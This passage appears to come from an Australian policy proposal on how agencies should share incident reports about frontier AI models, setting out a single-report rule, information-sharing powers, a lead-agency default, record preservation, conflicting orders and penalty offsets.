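The most useful provision would let a company file one report for all the agencies. A report to any listed agency would count, from the moment it arrives, as a report to every listed agency entitled to one. The receiving agency would have four hours to pass it on. The list would include the frontier regulator, eSafety, the privacy regulator, the Signals Directorate and, for financial companies, APRA. The company would have to report the basic facts by the shortest deadline that applies, and each agency could ask for more later. The company would still have to tell the people affected. In the example, the developer would file one report instead of two, by 11 February, and a bank that used the same chatbot could add its details to that report.

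The new regulator and eSafety need legal authority to forward information to each other. The duty-of-care draft would let eSafety disclose information to any Commonwealth entity from the day after Royal Assent, which would probably cover the new regulator without further amendment. But the draft doesn't require eSafety to share information, and it doesn't authorise other agencies to share information with eSafety. The frontier Act should give them that authority and make sharing compulsory when someone is in danger.

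Gaps between agencies need a different rule, because each agency can assume that the other is acting. The frontier regulator should be responsible for any incident involving a frontier model, released or not, until another agency accepts the lead in writing. In the example, eSafety would accept the lead on 8 February for the harm to the child, and the frontier regulator would remain responsible for the question about the model. The Act should not exempt a matter from the frontier regulator's powers merely because eSafety could also deal with it, since that exemption would lead to months of legal argument over which law covered a companion chatbot.

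Four shorter clauses would deal with the collisions:

- No agency may demand a copy of a protected report or use it to seek a penalty. Any agency may still demand the company's original records.
- When the first report arrives, the company must preserve the relevant records in a sealed copy, even if another law would have it delete them. The privacy regulator decides when the copy can go.
- An agency must consult the others before it orders a change to a frontier model or an app built on one, except in an emergency. If two orders conflict, the company may obey the one that better protects life and safety, and the agencies have 48 hours to agree on a single order.
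- A court that sets a penalty must take into account any penalty that the company has already paid for the same conduct under another Act.

A company could use the third clause to delay by claiming a conflict. Any company that claims one should therefore have to notify both agencies within six hours and explain in writing why it cannot obey both orders.
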